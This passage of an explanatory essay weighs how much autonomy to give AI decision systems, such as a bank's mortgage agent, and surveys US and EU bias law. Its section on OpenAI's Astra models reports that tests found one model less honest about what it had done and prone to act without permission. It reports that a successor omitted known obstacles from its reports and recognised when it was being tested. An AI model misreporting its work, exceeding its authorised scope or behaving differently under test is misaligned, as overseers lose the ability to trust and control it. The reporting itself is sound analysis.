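The observer level is best if a biased decision does less than about $53 of harm, the approver level is best between that and about $1,070, and the operator level is best above that. A bank could therefore let its agent send reminders about missing documents by itself, but have an officer decide whenever a refusal is likely.

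The bank could get real figures by adapting the *assisted evaluation* described in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives it more help in each new round until it reaches that rate. The test is meant to find the least human involvement the agent needs. If the bank used counterfactual pairs as the tasks, it could also measure how much bias remained at each level of help.

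The paper also proposes *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. That body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate, which would lapse if the agent's tools or environment changed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels and requires more rigorous controls at the higher ones. An autonomy certificate could show that the bank's agent always asks for approval before it refuses anyone, but not that the agent has good reasons for proposing a refusal or that the officer properly reviews the proposal before approving it.

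Others would restrict a system only after evidence of harm. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports some views that lean this way, though they concern AI risks in general, not bias. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, agreed that caution was needed but said that AI companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings were becoming a panic. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed predictions of human extinction as "doomsday narratives".

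The disagreement is partly about whether safety or harm has to be proved. If the bank finds one biased output in a sample of 50, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 9.1%, and separately 95% confident that it is at least 0.1%. Someone who wants proof of safety will use the upper bound and restrict the system if a biased decision does more than about $9 of harm, while someone who wants proof of harm will use the lower bound and restrict it only if the harm is more than about $780.

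Restricting a system before there is evidence of bias can deprive people of benefits without anyone noticing, such as loans that a more accurate system would have approved. Waiting for evidence can avoid this, and it works well when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. Biased refusals are neither, because each applicant sees only one decision. A bank that waits should at least record enough to discover the bias and be ready to compensate anyone harmed in the meantime.

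Another argument is that competition will decide how much autonomy AI systems keep, whatever anyone prefers. CBS News reports the claim that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. That concern has little to do with a mortgage adviser, but the bank has competitors too. If restricting its agent slows decisions, some applicants may go to a lender that doesn't impose the same restrictions.

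Suppose a share s of applicants leave for a rival with the unrestricted system. The restriction then changes the total value per applicant, counting both lenders, by

(1 − s) × ((p₁ − p₂)h − (1 − r)V)

When customers leave, the restriction's net effect shrinks but doesn't change sign, so a restriction that was worthwhile for all the applicants together is still worthwhile for those who stay. But the bank loses the profit from everyone who leaves, so it may drop a restriction that benefits the public. This is a reason to bind all lenders by a rule rather than have no restriction.

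### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, despite strong competition, OpenAI gave up some usefulness by scrapping the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's tests showed that it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission or use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

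Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Exceeding that scope and giving up are both unintended leanings, so they are biases in the broader sense. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within scope, so the company did not release it.

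OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing that decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. Competition evidently didn't prevent the delay, though it may have shortened it.

OpenAI also gave up some usefulness with GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tightened the model's restrictions on cybersecurity because its tests showed that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that this would limit some legitimate research, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the cybersecurity tasks it permits. Those who lose out are mostly defenders looking for flaws, while everyone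 an attacker might have harmed benefits.

Reliability problems also remained. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's decision in September was therefore a judgment about how much unreliability to accept, not a commitment to withhold every model with a flaw in its reporting. Outsiders can't check that judgment with a rule like the bank's without estimates of the rates, the harm and the value lost.

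### What the law requires

New York City has relied on disclosure. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a bias audit and publish the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. An audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.75. This ratio measures demographic parity and is not a counterfactual test.

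The law sets no ratio a tool has to reach. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, under city guidance, employers don't have to act on the outcome. An employer can therefore publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The public learns something about p₁, but the employer still makes the rest of the decision.

Compliance also appears to be low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).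 The city agency had looked at 32 companies and identified one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Enforcement may improve. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to become more aggressive under its new commissioner, with more money and staff. That prediction is about the agency's work in general, so bias audits may or may not be a priority.

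State law adds consequences that the city's audit rule lacks. In December 2025, New York State wrote *disparate impact* into its human rights law, so a practice can be illegal because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job, the business needs it, and no less discriminatory practice would meet that need. The last requirement resembles the comparison between a restricted and an unrestricted system. If a restricted tool would do the job with less discrimination, the employer will find it hard to justify the unrestricted one.

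Illinois has had a similar rule for AI since January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on duties during design and use. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the bank's scoring network. Providers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it. The Act mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it sets no maximum rate of biased decisions and doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

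These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bank therefore has 16 more months without these duties, during which its applicants lack the protection. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest using the delay to improve the assessments, for example by requiring banks and other users of these systems to involve affected groups, which the Act now encourages only "where appropriate".

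In 2026 California limited AI autonomy directly by banning employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. It also provided for a registry of AI auditors. The ban treats dismissal as too serious for an unsupervised system, whatever its measured rate of bias, but it will achieve little if managers approve whatever the system recommends. A registry can make auditors easier to find and hold to account, but an audit will still be limited by its definition of bias. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules for employers who screen candidates with AI as increasingly complex. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists California with Connecticut, Illinois, New Jersey, New York State and New York City.

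The US federal government uses its buying power to target a different kind of bias, political slant. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is that models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second is that they should be politically neutral. The order says neutral models don't favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. As with any test for political slant, an agency first has to choose a standard of neutrality.

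The federal government has moved away from disparate impact liability. An order from April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed it for organisations that receive federal funding. Federal laws against employment discrimination still apply to automated decisions, according to Legal 500. A company could therefore sell a model to a federal agency as unbiased, and an employer in New York could still face a discrimination claim for using the same model to screen applicants.
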